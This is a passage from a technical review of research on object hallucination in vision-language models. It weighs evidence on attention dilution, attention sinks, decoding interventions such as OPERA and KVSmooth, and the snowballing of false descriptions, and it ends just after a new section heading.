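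Favero and colleagues' decoding method, M3ID, strengthens the contrast between the runs with and without the image as the text grows. It multiplies the image's contribution to each token's log probability by (e^{λt} − 1), where t is the number of tokens generated so far, and adds the result to that log probability. It does this only when the model is not already confident of the next token. If λ were 0.01, the multiplier would be 0.1 after 10 tokens, 1.7 after 100 and 6.4 after 200. They report that the method cut the percentage of hallucinated objects in captions by 25% for LLaVA-13B.

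### Long chains of reasoning

Models that reason step by step can write thousands of tokens before they answer, so dilution should affect them far more than it affects captioning models. Sun, Sun and colleagues tested how much one such model depends on the image by removing it partway through the reasoning (*Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning*, 2025). They ran QVQ-72B-Preview, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, on MathVista, a set of maths questions about images. They first dropped the 30.9% of questions that the model could answer from the text alone. For the rest, they divided the model's reasoning into eight equal parts, kept the text up to a chosen point, removed the image and had the model finish.

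Accuracy was 43.1% when the image stayed and 40.9% when it was removed halfway through. Removing it early lowered accuracy by about 20%. The procedure also cleared the model's stored activations, so after the removal the model could get visual information only from the words it had already written.

Sun and colleagues call this visual forgetting and conclude that the model relies too much on its own text. But a careful solver who had copied every length and angle from a diagram into notes would get the same result. The experiment shows that half the reasoning text was nearly enough to reach the usual accuracy, but not how many of the remaining errors a second look at the image would have corrected.

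Their remedy is to insert a compressed copy of the image partway through the reasoning, with a prompt such as "Let me see the image again", and to train the model on such examples. The model scored 3.4 points above the previous best, averaged over five maths benchmarks. If the copy only countered dilution, the effect should be modest, because even a full-size second copy after 500 words in the worked example would raise the image's share of attention only from 5% to 9%. The new copy is also much closer to the current word, which would help if positional decay matters.

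Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Remember-R1*, instead used reinforcement learning to reward sustained attention to the image. Their memory reward is

r = 1 + (average image share at the end − average image share at the start)

measured in the last layer. Two further rewards favour naming visible details, especially late in the reasoning, and directing attention to the parts of the image that matter for the question. After training, the image share of Qwen2.5-VL still declined, but more slowly.

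A model could also earn a higher memory reward by attending less to the image at the start, or by writing a shorter answer, which dilutes attention less. In Chen and colleagues' results for the three-billion-parameter model, training on correct answers alone averaged 54.8% across seven benchmarks, and training with all the rewards averaged 57.6%. Removing the memory reward lowered that average by 1.1 points, while removing the reward for naming details lowered it by 1.7 and removing the reward for attending to the relevant regions lowered it by 2.0. Keeping up total attention to the image therefore helped less than directing it to the relevant regions.

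## Whether low attention to the image causes hallucination

If models hallucinate because the share of attention on the image falls, then at a given point in a caption, a model should attend less to the image when it mentions a hallucinated object than when it mentions a real one. Raising the share should also reduce hallucination without making the model miss more objects that are in the image. The simplest correlations test neither prediction, because they compare objects at different points in the caption.

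### The size of the correlation

In *IKOD*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025) had eight open models describe 500 COCO images and measured the share of attention that went to the image, averaged over all layers and heads. Between the first and last twentieth of the caption, that share fell by 53–80% in seven models and by 26% in InstructBLIP, which compresses the image into 32 tokens. Hallucinated objects appeared later than real ones in the same caption, by 4.8 to 21.8 percentage points of caption length, and their mean image attention was 0.1–9.7% lower.

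Later position could explain that whole gap. Suppose the share of attention on the image falls steadily from 10% at the start of a caption to 4% at the end. An object 45% of the way through gets 7.3%, and one 55% of the way through gets 6.7%. The later object would get 8% less even if attention had nothing to do with hallucination.

IKOD tries to restore the image's share of attention by compressing the text. At each step, it runs the model a second time with fewer text tokens. It picks the text tokens that attended least to the image, groups each of the others with the nearest of these, and averages the keys and values in each group. It then adds a multiple of this run's scores to the ordinary scores. A merged token never gets more weight than the average of the tokens it replaces, so for a given query the image's share can only rise. In the earlier worked example, merging 260 text tokens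 into 52 would raise that share from 10% to 36%.

Yang and colleagues report less hallucination on CHAIR, POPE and AMBER, with no drop in the real objects mentioned. But merging also blurs the text the model has already written, so the improvement could come from that text having less influence.

*Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar correlation, mainly in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Hallucination was markedly more common among the 30% of tokens with the lowest share of attention on the image. Hallucinated tokens also clustered late in the captions, so position could again explain the correlation.

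They also measured how widely attention spreads over the image, using the entropy −Σ a_i log a_i, where a_i is the average attention on patch i across heads. The entropy was higher for hallucinated tokens. In one caption, attention converged on the computer when the model wrote "computer", but scattered across the picture when it wrote "potted plant", which wasn't there. Low total attention can't easily explain the higher entropy, because the weights don't sum to 1, so a smaller total would normally lower it. Position in the caption might explain it, since Jung and colleagues found that attention drifts to irrelevant patches later in a caption. Heads also disagreed more when predictions were less certain, for both real and hallucinated tokens, so their disagreement may just mark objects that are hard to recognize.

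### Attention or position

Chen and colleagues at Princeton University found that token position alone predicts hallucinations fairly well, then compared this predictor with two attention scores from earlier work. SVAR (Summed Visual Attention Ratio) adds up a word's attention to the image across a range of layers, by default 5 to 18, and a low total suggests hallucination. PAS (Prelim Attention Score) adds up the word's attention to the caption so far, by default in the first layer, and a high total suggests hallucination.

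The table gives each score's AUROC, which is how often, as a percentage, the score ranks a randomly chosen hallucinated object as more suspect than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing would give 50. The captions cover 5,000 COCO images.

| Model | Token position | SVAR | PAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 83.4 | 81.1 | 84.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 83.2 | 81.4 | 83.4 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 88.5 | 88.7 | 89.1 |
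| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.9 | 79.3 | 77.1 |
| InternVL2-8B | 77.0 | 81.0 | 78.8 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 72.2 | 76.2 | 74.9 |
| Average | 79.7 | 81.3 | 81.2 |

In the first three models, which all use Vicuna as their language model, counting tokens works about as well as measuring attention with SVAR. In the other three, SVAR leads by 4 to 5 points. Its advantage on Qwen3-VL is clearer in AUPRC, which gives more weight to finding the rare hallucinated objects. SVAR scores 50.5, counting tokens scores 37.2, and chance is 20.8.

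Chen and colleagues then tested how much the attention scores depend on position. They took objects mentioned in the fifth sentence of a caption or later, and either deleted all the earlier sentences or replaced them with filler of similar length that would suit almost any picture, such as a remark about balanced composition. Both changes remove most of what the caption said about the image, but only deletion moves the object earlier in the caption. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, position accounted for about 93% of the drop in the SVAR hallucination score and 98% of the drop in the PAS score.

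Chen and colleagues describe this dependence as a shortcut. Softmax dilution also predicts it, because deletion shortens the text. The test therefore shows that these scores depend mostly on how much text there is, and little on what it says. It can't show whether a low share of attention to the image causes errors. A later position in the text might lower attention and separately make errors more likely, for example because models describe large, obvious objects first and small, doubtful ones last. Or it might cause errors by lowering attention. Either would produce the correlations in the table.

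To separate attention from the usual order, Chen and colleagues asked the models to describe the smallest and least obvious things first. Hallucinations then came much earlier. For a fair comparison, the researchers looked at objects that appeared in both the ordinary and the reordered caption of the same image. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, SVAR and PAS fell almost to chance. They also lost much of their advantage on LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP, and less of it on the three newer models. If low attention caused hallucinations wherever they occurred, SVAR should still have detected the early ones.

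In another test, the researchers kept the captions but replaced every image with plain grey. SVAR and PAS still performed well on the LLaVA models and InstructBLIP, so on those models they can't mainly be measuring whether the image supports the word. SVAR's performance did drop on Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4. Adding SVAR and PAS to a detector based on position also improved the detector substantially on the three newer models, but made almost no difference on LLaVA-1.5-13B. Attention in the newer models therefore carries some information about hallucination that position doesn't, though this is only a correlation.

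### What the model attends to

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attention, Different Truths*, studied LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions of 500 COCO images. In layers 20–27, where object words attend most strongly to the image, total attention to the image was about the same for real and hallucinated objects. This doesn't necessarily conflict with IKOD's result, which averages all the layers, or with SVAR's, which by default comes from layers 5–18. A difference in attention limited to earlier layers would fit all three results.

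Correct and hallucinated objects differed in what the attended patches contained. Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens to the image tokens that received the most attention. When LLaVA correctly wrote "suitcase", those tokens decoded to pieces of words such as "suit" and "lug". When it hallucinated a cell phone, it attended to a blurry patch on the ground, and the tokens there did not decode to "phone".

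Wang and colleagues then masked the image patches that received the most attention and had the model caption the image again. In about two thirds of cases, the hallucinated object disappeared. The masked patches in these cases tended to be ambiguous, like a round, ceramic-looking area that led the model to write "bowl". In the remaining third, the object stayed in the caption and the model attended to other patches. A model describing a kitchen might still mention a microwave while attending to patches that the lens correctly decoded as other things. Wang and colleagues attribute the hallucinations that disappeared to visual uncertainty and those that stayed to the language prior.

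In the first group, amplifying attention to the image could make the error worse by giving the misleading patch more influence. The 2:1 ratio is less certain than the existence of the two groups, because masking part of an image can change the whole caption. An object could then disappear only because the model writes a different sentence. Masking the same number of randomly chosen patches would show how often that happens.

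Cao, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *When Looking Is Not Enough*, give an example of a model making a mistake while its attention to the image was high. They asked LLaVA-1.5 whether a cricket bat was under the batter's body. The correct answer was no, but the model answered yes with a probability of 58%. Attention to the image peaked at the layer that produced the wrong answer.

Cao and colleagues propose measuring the structure of attention instead, using its Laplacian energy. For each head, they compare the attention weight on each image patch with the weights on neighbouring patches. The usual calculation adds the four neighbouring weights and subtracts four times the patch's own weight. The energy is the square root of the sum of the squared results, averaged over heads. Putting 20% of a head's attention on one patch away from the edge gives an energy of 0.89, compared with less than 0.01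 when the same 20% is spread evenly over 576 patches.

In the cricket example, "yes" began to rise at the layer with the highest energy, and "no" briefly led at the layer with the lowest. Cao and colleagues also examined wrong answers on the hallucination questions in MME, a yes-or-no benchmark. The layer with the most attention to the image favoured the correct answer in 7.7% of these cases, and the layer with the lowest energy did so in 43%. They interpret the 43% as the model briefly recovering the truth. But if a layer's reading is always yes or no, random guessing would be right half the time, so the 43% may show only that this layer's reading has little to do with the final answer.

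High energy means concentrated attention, so the finding seems to contradict Li and colleagues' link between hallucination and scattered attention. But Li and colleagues compared hallucinated words with real ones, while Cao and colleagues compared layers within the same wrong answer. Without the same comparison of layers for correct answers, it is unclear whether the peak in energy also occurs when the model answers correctly.

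Errors about actions also show that more attention to the image doesn't guarantee a correct answer. *Verb Mirage* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested LLaVA-1.5 with questions such as whether someone in a photograph was washing a cup when the person was only holding it. When the correct answer was no, the model's last layer gave more attention to the image on questions the model got wrong than on those it got right. Every wrong answer to these questions is a yes, so the extra attention could be related to answering yes more than to being wrong. In multiple-choice questions, total attention to the image was about the same for right and wrong answers. In yes-or-no questions, the model gave less attention to the key areas of the image when it answered wrongly, so the location of its attention was more informative than the amount.

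### Changing attention directly

PAI, a method for reducing hallucination, amplifies the attention weights on image tokens. Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, tested it on LLaVA-1.5-7B with six benchmarks of paired questions, one answered yes and the other no. PAI changed accuracy by less than one point on each. Doubling the image weights did slightly better, with a gain of 2 points on a benchmark that uses photographs with objects digitally removed. These tests involve one-word answers, so PAI could still help in long captions, where attention to the image is much more diluted.

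Chan and colleagues argue that the problem is attention to the tokens before the image, which include a start marker and the system prompt (a standing instruction to the model). Earlier studies found that these tokens often receive more than 70% of all attention, though they carry little useful content. In the last eight layers, Chan and colleagues set the attention weights on these tokens to zero and scaled up the weights on the image and the question in proportion. If the tokens before the image had 70% of the attention, the image 10% and the question 20%, the shares would become 0%, 33% and 67%.

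This raised accuracy on five of the six benchmarks, mainly by reducing LLaVA's tendency to answer yes. Removing the system attention without scaling up the rest had little effect. The rates below for POPE's COCO questions are calculated from the reported accuracy and share of yes answers.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE | Adversarial: correct yes (%) | Adversarial: false yes (%) | Random: correct yes (%) | Random: false yes (%) |
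|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 90.1 | 25.7 | 90.1 | 9.3 |
| PAI | 90.6 | 27.1 | 90.5 | 9.7 |
| Image weights doubled | 88.2 | 20.9 | 88.2 | 6.7 |
| System attention redistributed | 80.6 | 10.4 | 80.7 | 3.3 |

Redistribution more than halved LLaVA's false yes answers, but the model also missed about twice as many real objects. As with contrastive decoding, much of the effect could therefore be a general shift in answers, this time towards no. The statistic d′ can help separate such a shift from a better ability to tell present objects from absent ones. It combines the rates of false yes answers and missed objects into one number, which stays the same under a general shift if the evidence is normally distributed. On the adversarial split, d′ rose only from 1.94 to 2.12. On NaturalBench, which asks about pairs of similar images, accuracy rose from 60.2% to 66.0%, but d′ fell from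 1.05 to 0.93. By this measure, redistribution mostly changed how readily the model said yes.

Other results also weaken the case that low attention to the image is the cause. On HallusionBench, which includes charts and optical illusions, giving all the system attention to the image raised accuracy from 45.6% to 51.5%, but giving it to the question raised accuracy to 58.0%. Moving attention from the question to the image gave only 47.2%. Always answering no would have scored 57.8%, so even 58.0% isn't strong evidence of better perception. In one open-ended test, Chan and colleagues asked LLaVA whether a pizza topped with strawberries was a normal scene. Redistributing attention changed its answer from yes to no, but its explanation called the topping unusual both times.

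The effect hardly extended to questions with options A and B, where accuracy on NaturalBench rose only from 68.9% to 69.3%. It also varied by model. The gains were similar on LLaVA-NeXT-7B but inconsistent on LLaVA-1.5-13B, where redistribution sometimes increased the bias towards yes. On Qwen2-VL-7B, accuracy never improved by more than 0.5%.

### Which causal claims survive

In Chan and colleagues' experiments on LLaVA-1.5-7B, moving attention between the image, the question and the system prompt in the first 16 layers consistently reduced accuracy. Removing all attention to the image in the last eight layers changed accuracy by less than two points on each of the six benchmarks. By that stage, the model has probably copied the visual information it uses into the text positions. Low image attention in those layers is therefore unlikely to be a main cause of its yes-or-no errors.

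For captions, the claim that a low total share of attention to the image causes hallucination is weakest for the LLaVA-1.5 models. Their attention scores add little predictive power beyond token position, and lose much of it when hallucinations come early. The masking experiment in *Same Attention, Different Truths* directly supports a narrower claim, that particular patches can lead the model to name an absent object and that removing them often removes the error. The content of the attended patches is therefore a more likely cause than the total attention they receive.

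The broader claim that low attention to the image causes hallucination remains open for Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma 4, where attention helps predict hallucinations even after accounting for position. A direct test would keep the caption fixed up to the object word and raise the share of attention given to the image in the layers SVAR uses. If low attention causes the error, this should lower the absent object's score relative to the scores of objects that are present.

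## Attention sinks and summary tokens

The attention that doesn't go to the image is spread unevenly over the text, and a few tokens receive much of it despite carrying little relevant content. Some image tokens also receive attention whatever the model is describing. Researchers call both kinds of token attention sinks. The sinks in the text include the start marker and certain tokens in the model's own answer. Explanations of hallucination mostly concern the sinks in the answer, which may act as summaries of what came before.

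### How researchers identify sinks

The start marker is the first token and is the same for every input. Because a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, the marker's vector contains nothing about the image or the question, yet later tokens give it a lot of attention. The usual explanation, which Shukla and Kira (2026) repeat in *SAGE*, is that a head's weights must sum to 1, so weight that isn't useful elsewhere still has to go somewhere, and the first token is available at every step.

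Such sinks also have unusual vectors. Drawing on earlier work on language models, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, describe massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few fixed dimensions of the residual stream. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, these are dimensions 1415 and 2533 of 4,096. For a token's vector x, they calculate

φ(x) = max_{d ∈ D} |x_d| / √(Σ x_i² / n)

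where D is the set of those dimensions and n is the number of entries in the vector. A token counts as a sink if φ is at least 20. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, one entry then accounts for about 10% of the vector's squared length (20²/4,096), or 400 times an even share.

Some image tokens pass the same test in the same dimensions. Most are in the background, and their positions in a given image stay the same whichever word the model is processing.

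To find sinks in generated text, researchers usually look at the attention map, which has a row for each attending token and a column for each token it can attend to. If all later tokens attend strongly to one token, such as a full stop or quotation mark, its column stands out. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Mirage in the Eyes* that up to 73.5% of the sinks in LLaVA-1.5's answers were tokens with little content, such as punctuation and articles. Shukla and Kira instead use a fixed list of punctuation marks and the words "and", "or", "but", "so" and "yet", so they count every comma as a sink, however little attention it gets.

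### The summary hypothesis

Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *OPERA*, propose that summary tokens lead to hallucination because the model uses them partly in place of the image. A full stop, for example, gathers information from the tokens before it, and later tokens attend strongly to the full stop and less to the image tokens at the start of the sequence. One vector can't hold everything in the image, so each summary loses visual detail. The model then relies more on learned associations. After a sentence about a road, it may write "cars" even if the road is empty.

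However, the image tokens remain available at every step, so a word can still attend to them directly. The hypothesis requires later words to take information from the summary instead of the image, and a strong column in the attention map doesn't show that they do. Kang and colleagues note that full stops and line breaks can also be sinks in ordinary language models, and that sinks in those models contribute little to the output despite their high attention weights. If the full stops in captions are similar, later words could attend to them strongly but take almost no information from them.

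As evidence, Huang and colleagues split captions of 5,000 COCO images at the summary tokens and calculated CHAIR for each piece. The scores rose with the number of preceding summaries. But pieces with more summaries before them also come later in the caption, where hallucinations are more common and attention to the image is more diluted, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the summary tokens.

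### How OPERA works

OPERA modifies beam search, a decoding method that keeps several partial captions, extends each with several possible next words and retains the highest-scoring results. OPERA lowers a candidate word's score if adding that word produces a strong summary pattern.

To measure the pattern, it takes a window of the most recent generated tokens, leaving out the image and the prompt. For each pair of tokens it uses the highest attention weight from any head, renormalizes the weights and multiplies them by 50, so that strong weights exceed 1 and weak ones fall below it. It then multiplies the values in each column and takes the largest product as the penalty:

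penalty = max_j Π_{i ≥ j} 50 · a(i, j)

where a(i, j) is the weight that token i gives to token j. The product is large only if the later tokens keep attending to the same token. A single strong weight could produce a large sum, but here weak weights in the other rows would cancel it.

Suppose a caption ends with "table. A" and the model is considering "fork" as the next word. After multiplication by 50, the weights might be:

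| Attending token | table | full stop | A | fork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| table | 1.5 | – | – | – |
| full stop | 0.5 | 1.5 | – | – |
| A | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | – |
| fork | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Column product | 0.19 | 6.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The full stop has the largest product, so the penalty is 6. If "fork" had a score of 12, the penalty would lower it to 6. Suppose "napkin" started at 10.5 and gave the full stop half as much attention. Its penalty would be 3 and its final score 7.5, so it would rank above "fork".

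Over a longer window, the products become extreme. Fifteen values of 2 multiply to about 33,000, and fifteen values of 0.5 multiply to about 0.00003, so the penalty is either overwhelming or negligible. This may explain why the multiplier on the penalty has little effect. When Huang and colleagues varied it from 0.1 to 10, LLaVA-1.5's CHAIRs score stayed between 44.6 and 47.6.

A column becomes visible only after several more words, and by then every candidate caption may contain the error. OPERA therefore records which token had the largest product at each recent step. If the same token is recorded at least 15 times, decoding returns to that token and chooses a different next word. After five returns to the same token, decoding goes back one token further.

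The table shows CHAIRs for four seven-billion-parameter models with a limit of 512 tokens. Shikra is an open model from 2023.

| Decoding | InstructBLIP | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA-1.5 | Shikra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 58.8 | 31.8 | 45.0 | 55.8 |
| Beam search | 55.6 | 30.6 | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Beam search with penalty | 48.2 | 27.4 | 45.2 | 41.8 |
| Beam search with penalty and rollback | 46.4 | 26.2 | 44.6 | 36.2 |

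The full OPERA method helps most on Shikra. On LLaVA-1.5, it beats beam search by 4.2 points but greedy decoding by only 0.4. *KVSmooth* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later found that OPERA did better than greedy decoding on MiniGPT-4 (27.4 against 31.8, where lower is better) but worse on LLaVA-1.5 (44.2 against 41.8) and InstructBLIP (68.0 against 61.4).

If hallucinations build up with each summary, OPERA should help most in long captions, but it did so on only one of the four models, MiniGPT-4. On LLaVA-1.5, it reduced CHAIRs by 24% relative to beam search with a 64-token limit and by only 9% with a 512-token limit. The relative reduction was also larger for short captions on InstructBLIP and, slightly, on Shikra.

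### Timing and the missing base rate

Huang and colleagues report that hallucinations often start within 10 tokens of a summary pattern. In tests on COCO and HalluBench, a benchmark with detailed image annotations, Shukla and Kira found that 88.4% of hallucination errors occurred within five decoding steps after a token on their list.

To interpret these figures, we need the base rate, the share of all words that fall in the same window. Captions contain so many commas, full stops and "and"s that most words may come soon after one. For example, Huang and colleagues print a LLaVA-1.5 caption of a surfer that has 85 words and 12 tokens from Shukla and Kira's list. If each word and punctuation mark counts as one token, 48 of the words (56%) come within five tokens after a listed one. The share is 69% if we exclude the first 15 words, which have no listed token before them.

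One caption is only a rough guide, and object words may have a different base rate from other words. If the caption is typical, 88.4% is still above chance, but by much less than it first appears. Neither paper reports how often correctly named objects fall in the same window, so neither controls for the base rate.

A test of SAGE, Shukla and Kira's method for reducing hallucination, is the closest thing to a control. Whenever the model writes a token on the list, SAGE takes the nouns and adjectives written since the previous listed token and uses gradients to find the image regions that most influenced them. It then compares those regions with the ones the new listed token attends to. If the regions overlap enough, SAGE sharpens attention on the image. Otherwise, it spreads attention more widely.

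On LLaVA-1.5, SAGE reached a CHAIRs of 21.3 when it intervened at punctuation and conjunctions, compared with 39.4 when it intervened every 10 tokens. Punctuation and conjunctions could be better places to intervene because they mark the ends of phrases, which gives SAGE complete descriptions to check, whether or not these tokens draw unusual attention. Timing alone wasn't enough, since CHAIRs was 47.4 when SAGE intervened at the same tokens without using gradients.

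The size of SAGE's gain is uncertain too. The 21.3 is an average over limits of 256 and 512 tokens, but a separate test with the same settings and a limit of 512 gave 29.7. For the average to be 21.3, the result at 256 tokens would have to be about 12.9. That gap is hard to explain, since LLaVA-1.5's captions averaged only 118 tokens in Wang and Lai's tests, well below both limits.

### Why summary tokens might favour absent objects

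Jiang and colleagues propose that hallucination can arise when a token spreads its attention widely. They measure this spread as the entropy of the token's attention weights over all earlier tokens, averaged across heads. A head that puts 90% of its weight on one patch passes on mostly that patch's content, while a head that spreads its weight evenly over 800 tokens passes on about 0.1% of each. A token with high entropy therefore has a vector close to the average of everything before it. Jiang and colleagues argue that this vector attracts attention from many later tokens because it is similar to their vectors. In their account, later words then draw on a blurred mixture with little specific visual information, which makes plausible but absent objects more likely to appear in the description.

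In 200 images, tokens with higher entropy tended to receive more attention from later tokens. The scores of hallucinated objects rose over a caption, while those of real objects fell. Hallucinated objects tended to rank somewhat higher when entropy was higher, but this relationship was weaker or slightly negative for real objects.

The link that Jiang and colleagues call causal is a correlation, and position in the caption could explain it. Entropy can rise as a caption grows because there are more tokens to attend to. Rising entropy would correlate positively with the rising scores of hallucinated objects and negatively with the falling scores of real ones, even if sinks had no effect on either.

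Their method, KVSmooth, does intervene. It mixes each new token's key with the key of the token before it,

K′_t = (1 − λ) K_t + λ K_{t−1}

and does the same with the values. The mixing weight λ is larger when a token's entropy is high compared with other recent tokens, so that likely sinks have less influence of their own.

On LLaVA-1.5, CHAIRs fell from 41.8 to 18.2. F1 for the objects in the captions rose from 77.5 to 79.2, so the model wasn't simply naming fewer objects. On AMBER, CHAIR fell from 6.1 to 3.1 for LLaVA-1.5 but rose from 15.3 to 17.8 for MiniGPT-4.

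KVSmooth changes every generated token, so these gains don't show that sinks were the problem. With the LLaVA-1.5 settings, λ ranges from 0.7 to 0.93, so even a token with low entropy gets at least 70% of its stored key and value from the token before it. The benefit could come from weakening the influence of the generated text as a whole, as may also happen in IKOD, which merges text tokens. A constant λ did worse, with a CHAIRs of 36.2, but Jiang and colleagues chose that constant for its F1, and it may have applied a different amount of smoothing on average. Assigning the same λ values to tokens at random would test whether targeting the sinks matters.

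In *Mirage in the Eyes*, Wang and colleagues used CLIP to compare each sentence of an answer with the image, and found that the average similarity was lower after a sink token than before it. They also found that the sink tokens' middle-layer vectors were more similar to the average vector of the image and prompt than other generated tokens' vectors were, which fits the idea that sink tokens contain a summary.

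But the training data may be a simpler explanation for the fall in similarity. The answers used to train LLaVA, which GPT-4 wrote, show the same decline after their first few sentences. They typically describe the picture first and then add general remarks and associations. A model that learned this structure would produce less image-specific text later in its answers, and sinks might mark the change without causing it. Lower similarity also doesn't necessarily mean hallucination, since a remark about a peaceful atmosphere can be accurate and still match the image less closely than a list of objects.

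### Sinks among image tokens

Image sinks appear to be mostly harmless. When Kang and colleagues stopped text tokens from attending to them, performance barely changed, but blocking the same number of random image tokens lowered it sharply. The sinks also added little to the text tokens' residual stream, despite receiving high attention weights.

The weight on sinks might still be more useful elsewhere. Kang and colleagues' method, Visual Attention Redistribution (VAR), takes 60% of the weight on all sinks, including the start marker, and moves it to the image tokens that are not sinks, in proportion to their existing weights. If a head gives 50% of its attention to the start marker, 5% to image sinks, 15% to other image tokens and 30% to ordinary text, VAR moves 33 percentage points to the other image tokens, raising their share from 15% to 48%.

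VAR does this only in heads that give at least 20% of their attention to the image, with enough of that on tokens that aren't sinks. When Kang and colleagues applied it to every head, the model could no longer produce usable answers, possibly because a head attending to a sink normally adds little to the output, and moving its attention to other tokens makes it add more.

The effect on captions was small. CHAIRs fell from 45.0 to 43.2 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 30.5 to 30.1 for Qwen2-VL-7B. Accuracy on POPE rose by about one point for both models. Irrelevant image tokens may draw attention away from useful ones, but correcting this removes few hallucinations.

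Zhang, Quan and colleagues (2024) seem to disagree in *Seeing Clearly by Layer Two*, where they found that image sinks can help. When LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote captions, its first two layers had more "dense" heads, meaning heads with many image sinks, for real objects than for hallucinated ones. Their method, Enhancing Attention Heads, finds the densest head in an early layer and copies its attention map to the other heads in that layer. This lowered CHAIRs from 47.0 to 36.4 and made the captions slightly longer, but recall of real objects fell from 76.6% to 74.9%.

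The disagreement is mostly about definitions. Zhang and colleagues count an image token as a sink if its average attention weight exceeds 0.0015, without checking for massive activations, and they call a head dense if more than 15% of the 576 image tokens are sinks. A head that spread all its attention evenly over the image would give each token 0.0017, so every token would count as a sink. Dense heads may therefore attend to much of the image, which could help the model even if the few background tokens that Kang and colleagues identify contribute almost nothing.

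Copying one head's map to the whole layer also makes all the heads attend to the same places, which changes far more than the number of sinks. The improvement shows that early attention affects hallucination, but not that sink density is the reason.

### Storing a summary in the first token

The start marker receives a lot of attention but contains no information about the input. In *BOS Summary*, Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) propose using it to store a summary of the prompt. While the model processes the prompt, they let the marker attend to all the image and text tokens at one chosen layer. The marker's vector then includes the summary, which every later token can use in the layers above. They leave the rest of the attention mask unchanged, and the method needs no training.

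This need not conflict with OPERA's hypothesis that relying on summaries causes errors, because the new summary comes directly from the prompt, not through text the model has written, and the image tokens remain available alongside it. Zhu and colleagues also report that the marker became a weaker sink once it carried information, and that attention shifted towards the content of the prompt.

The method helped more with reasoning than with object hallucination. Zhu and colleagues compared it with asking the model directly and with prompting it to reason step by step, which their method also does. MMStar is a test of general visual understanding.

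| Model | POPE accuracy, direct (%) | POPE accuracy, step by step (%) | POPE accuracy, BOS Summary (%) | MMStar gain over step by step (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 83.5 | 84.9 | 85.0 | +2.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 89.2 | 88.1 | 89.3 | +1.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 83.9 | 82.2 | 82.8 | +1.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.6 | 85.1 | 84.7 | +2.6 |

BOS Summary clearly improved POPE accuracy over direct questions only on Qwen2.5-VL, where step-by-step prompting alone did almost as well. It made almost no difference on Qwen3-VL and the larger Gemma model, and lowered accuracy on the smaller Gemma model. None of the study's four image benchmarks uses captions, so it remains unknown whether a stored summary reduces hallucination late in a long description. Under OPERA's hypothesis, the loss of visual detail should be greatest there.

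## How a model's own text leads to further hallucinations

A vision-language model uses every word it writes as input for the next one, whether or not the word matches the image. If it writes "fork" when describing a table that has none, words that often follow "fork" become more likely, and some of them may name other absent objects, an effect researchers call snowballing.

Suppose a model wrongly writes "fork" in 57% of its descriptions of such a table. It hallucinates a spoon in 30% of the descriptions where it has already written "fork" and in 10% of the rest. Overall, the false spoon appears in 0.57 × 30% + 0.43 × 10% ≈ 21% of descriptions. Preventing the false fork would cut that to 10%, so the fork accounts for about half of the false spoons.

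This effect is hard to measure in ordinary captions. A dark or cluttered photograph could make two errors in the same caption more likely, so finding them together doesn't show that one caused the other. Wang and Lai found that errors were concentrated in some captions, which could be due to snowballing or to difficult images.

Earlier text can also lead to errors even when it is accurate. The model attends less to the image as the text gets longer, and text that calls for more detail may lead it to name objects it can't identify. Researchers can test the effect of a false object by replacing it in the text with a real one, and the effect of length by adding irrelevant text. Counting real and false objects separately shows whether the model has become less accurate or is only naming more objects.

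### A false description earlier in the conversation

In *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhong, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of false text with MMHalSnowball, a benchmark of 4,973 conversations. They took questions about photographs, such as what colour a boy's trousers are, and the correct answers from the GQA dataset. For each question, ChatGPT wrote a false answer and a detailed description of the image that supported it. In each conversation, the user asks for a description of the image, the false description appears as the model's reply, and the user then asks the original question.

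Zhong and colleagues compared the model's answers when a false description preceded the question with its answers to the question alone. As controls, they replaced the false description with a true one or with an exchange unrelated to the image's content.

| Accuracy (%) | Question alone | After a true description | After an irrelevant exchange | After a false description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 71.2 | 89.3 | 65.4 | 15.0 |
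| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 72.1 | 90.9 | 70.2 | 14.7 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 77.9 | 87.8 | 74.6 | 20.0 |
| CogVLM | 75.2 | 93.2 | 74.7 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4V | 60.5 | – | – | 52.0 |

After a false description, the 15 open models' accuracy fell by between 31 and 73 percentage points. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave the planted false answer to 78% of the questions it had answered correctly without a description. Accuracy rose after true descriptions of similar length, so length can't explain the drop. GPT-4V lost only 8.5 points and sometimes corrected the false description, though it refused to answer about 12% of the questions without a description, which lowered its starting accuracy.

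The models seem to take the answer from the text whenever the text contains one, which helps when the text is true and causes errors when it is false. The benchmark therefore shows that an error persists once it is in the conversation. It doesn't show that hallucinating one object, such as a fork, leads a model to hallucinate another, such as a spoon, because the false description already contains the wrong answer.

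The descriptions were also artificial, but a smaller study by Zhong and colleagues used real hallucinations. GPT-4V, LLaVA-1.5 and mPLUG-Owl2 described images, then answered questions about details they had hallucinated. When the hallucination was still in the context, the models repeated it on more than 59% of the questions that they answered correctly in a separate conversation.

### Reducing the influence of earlier answers

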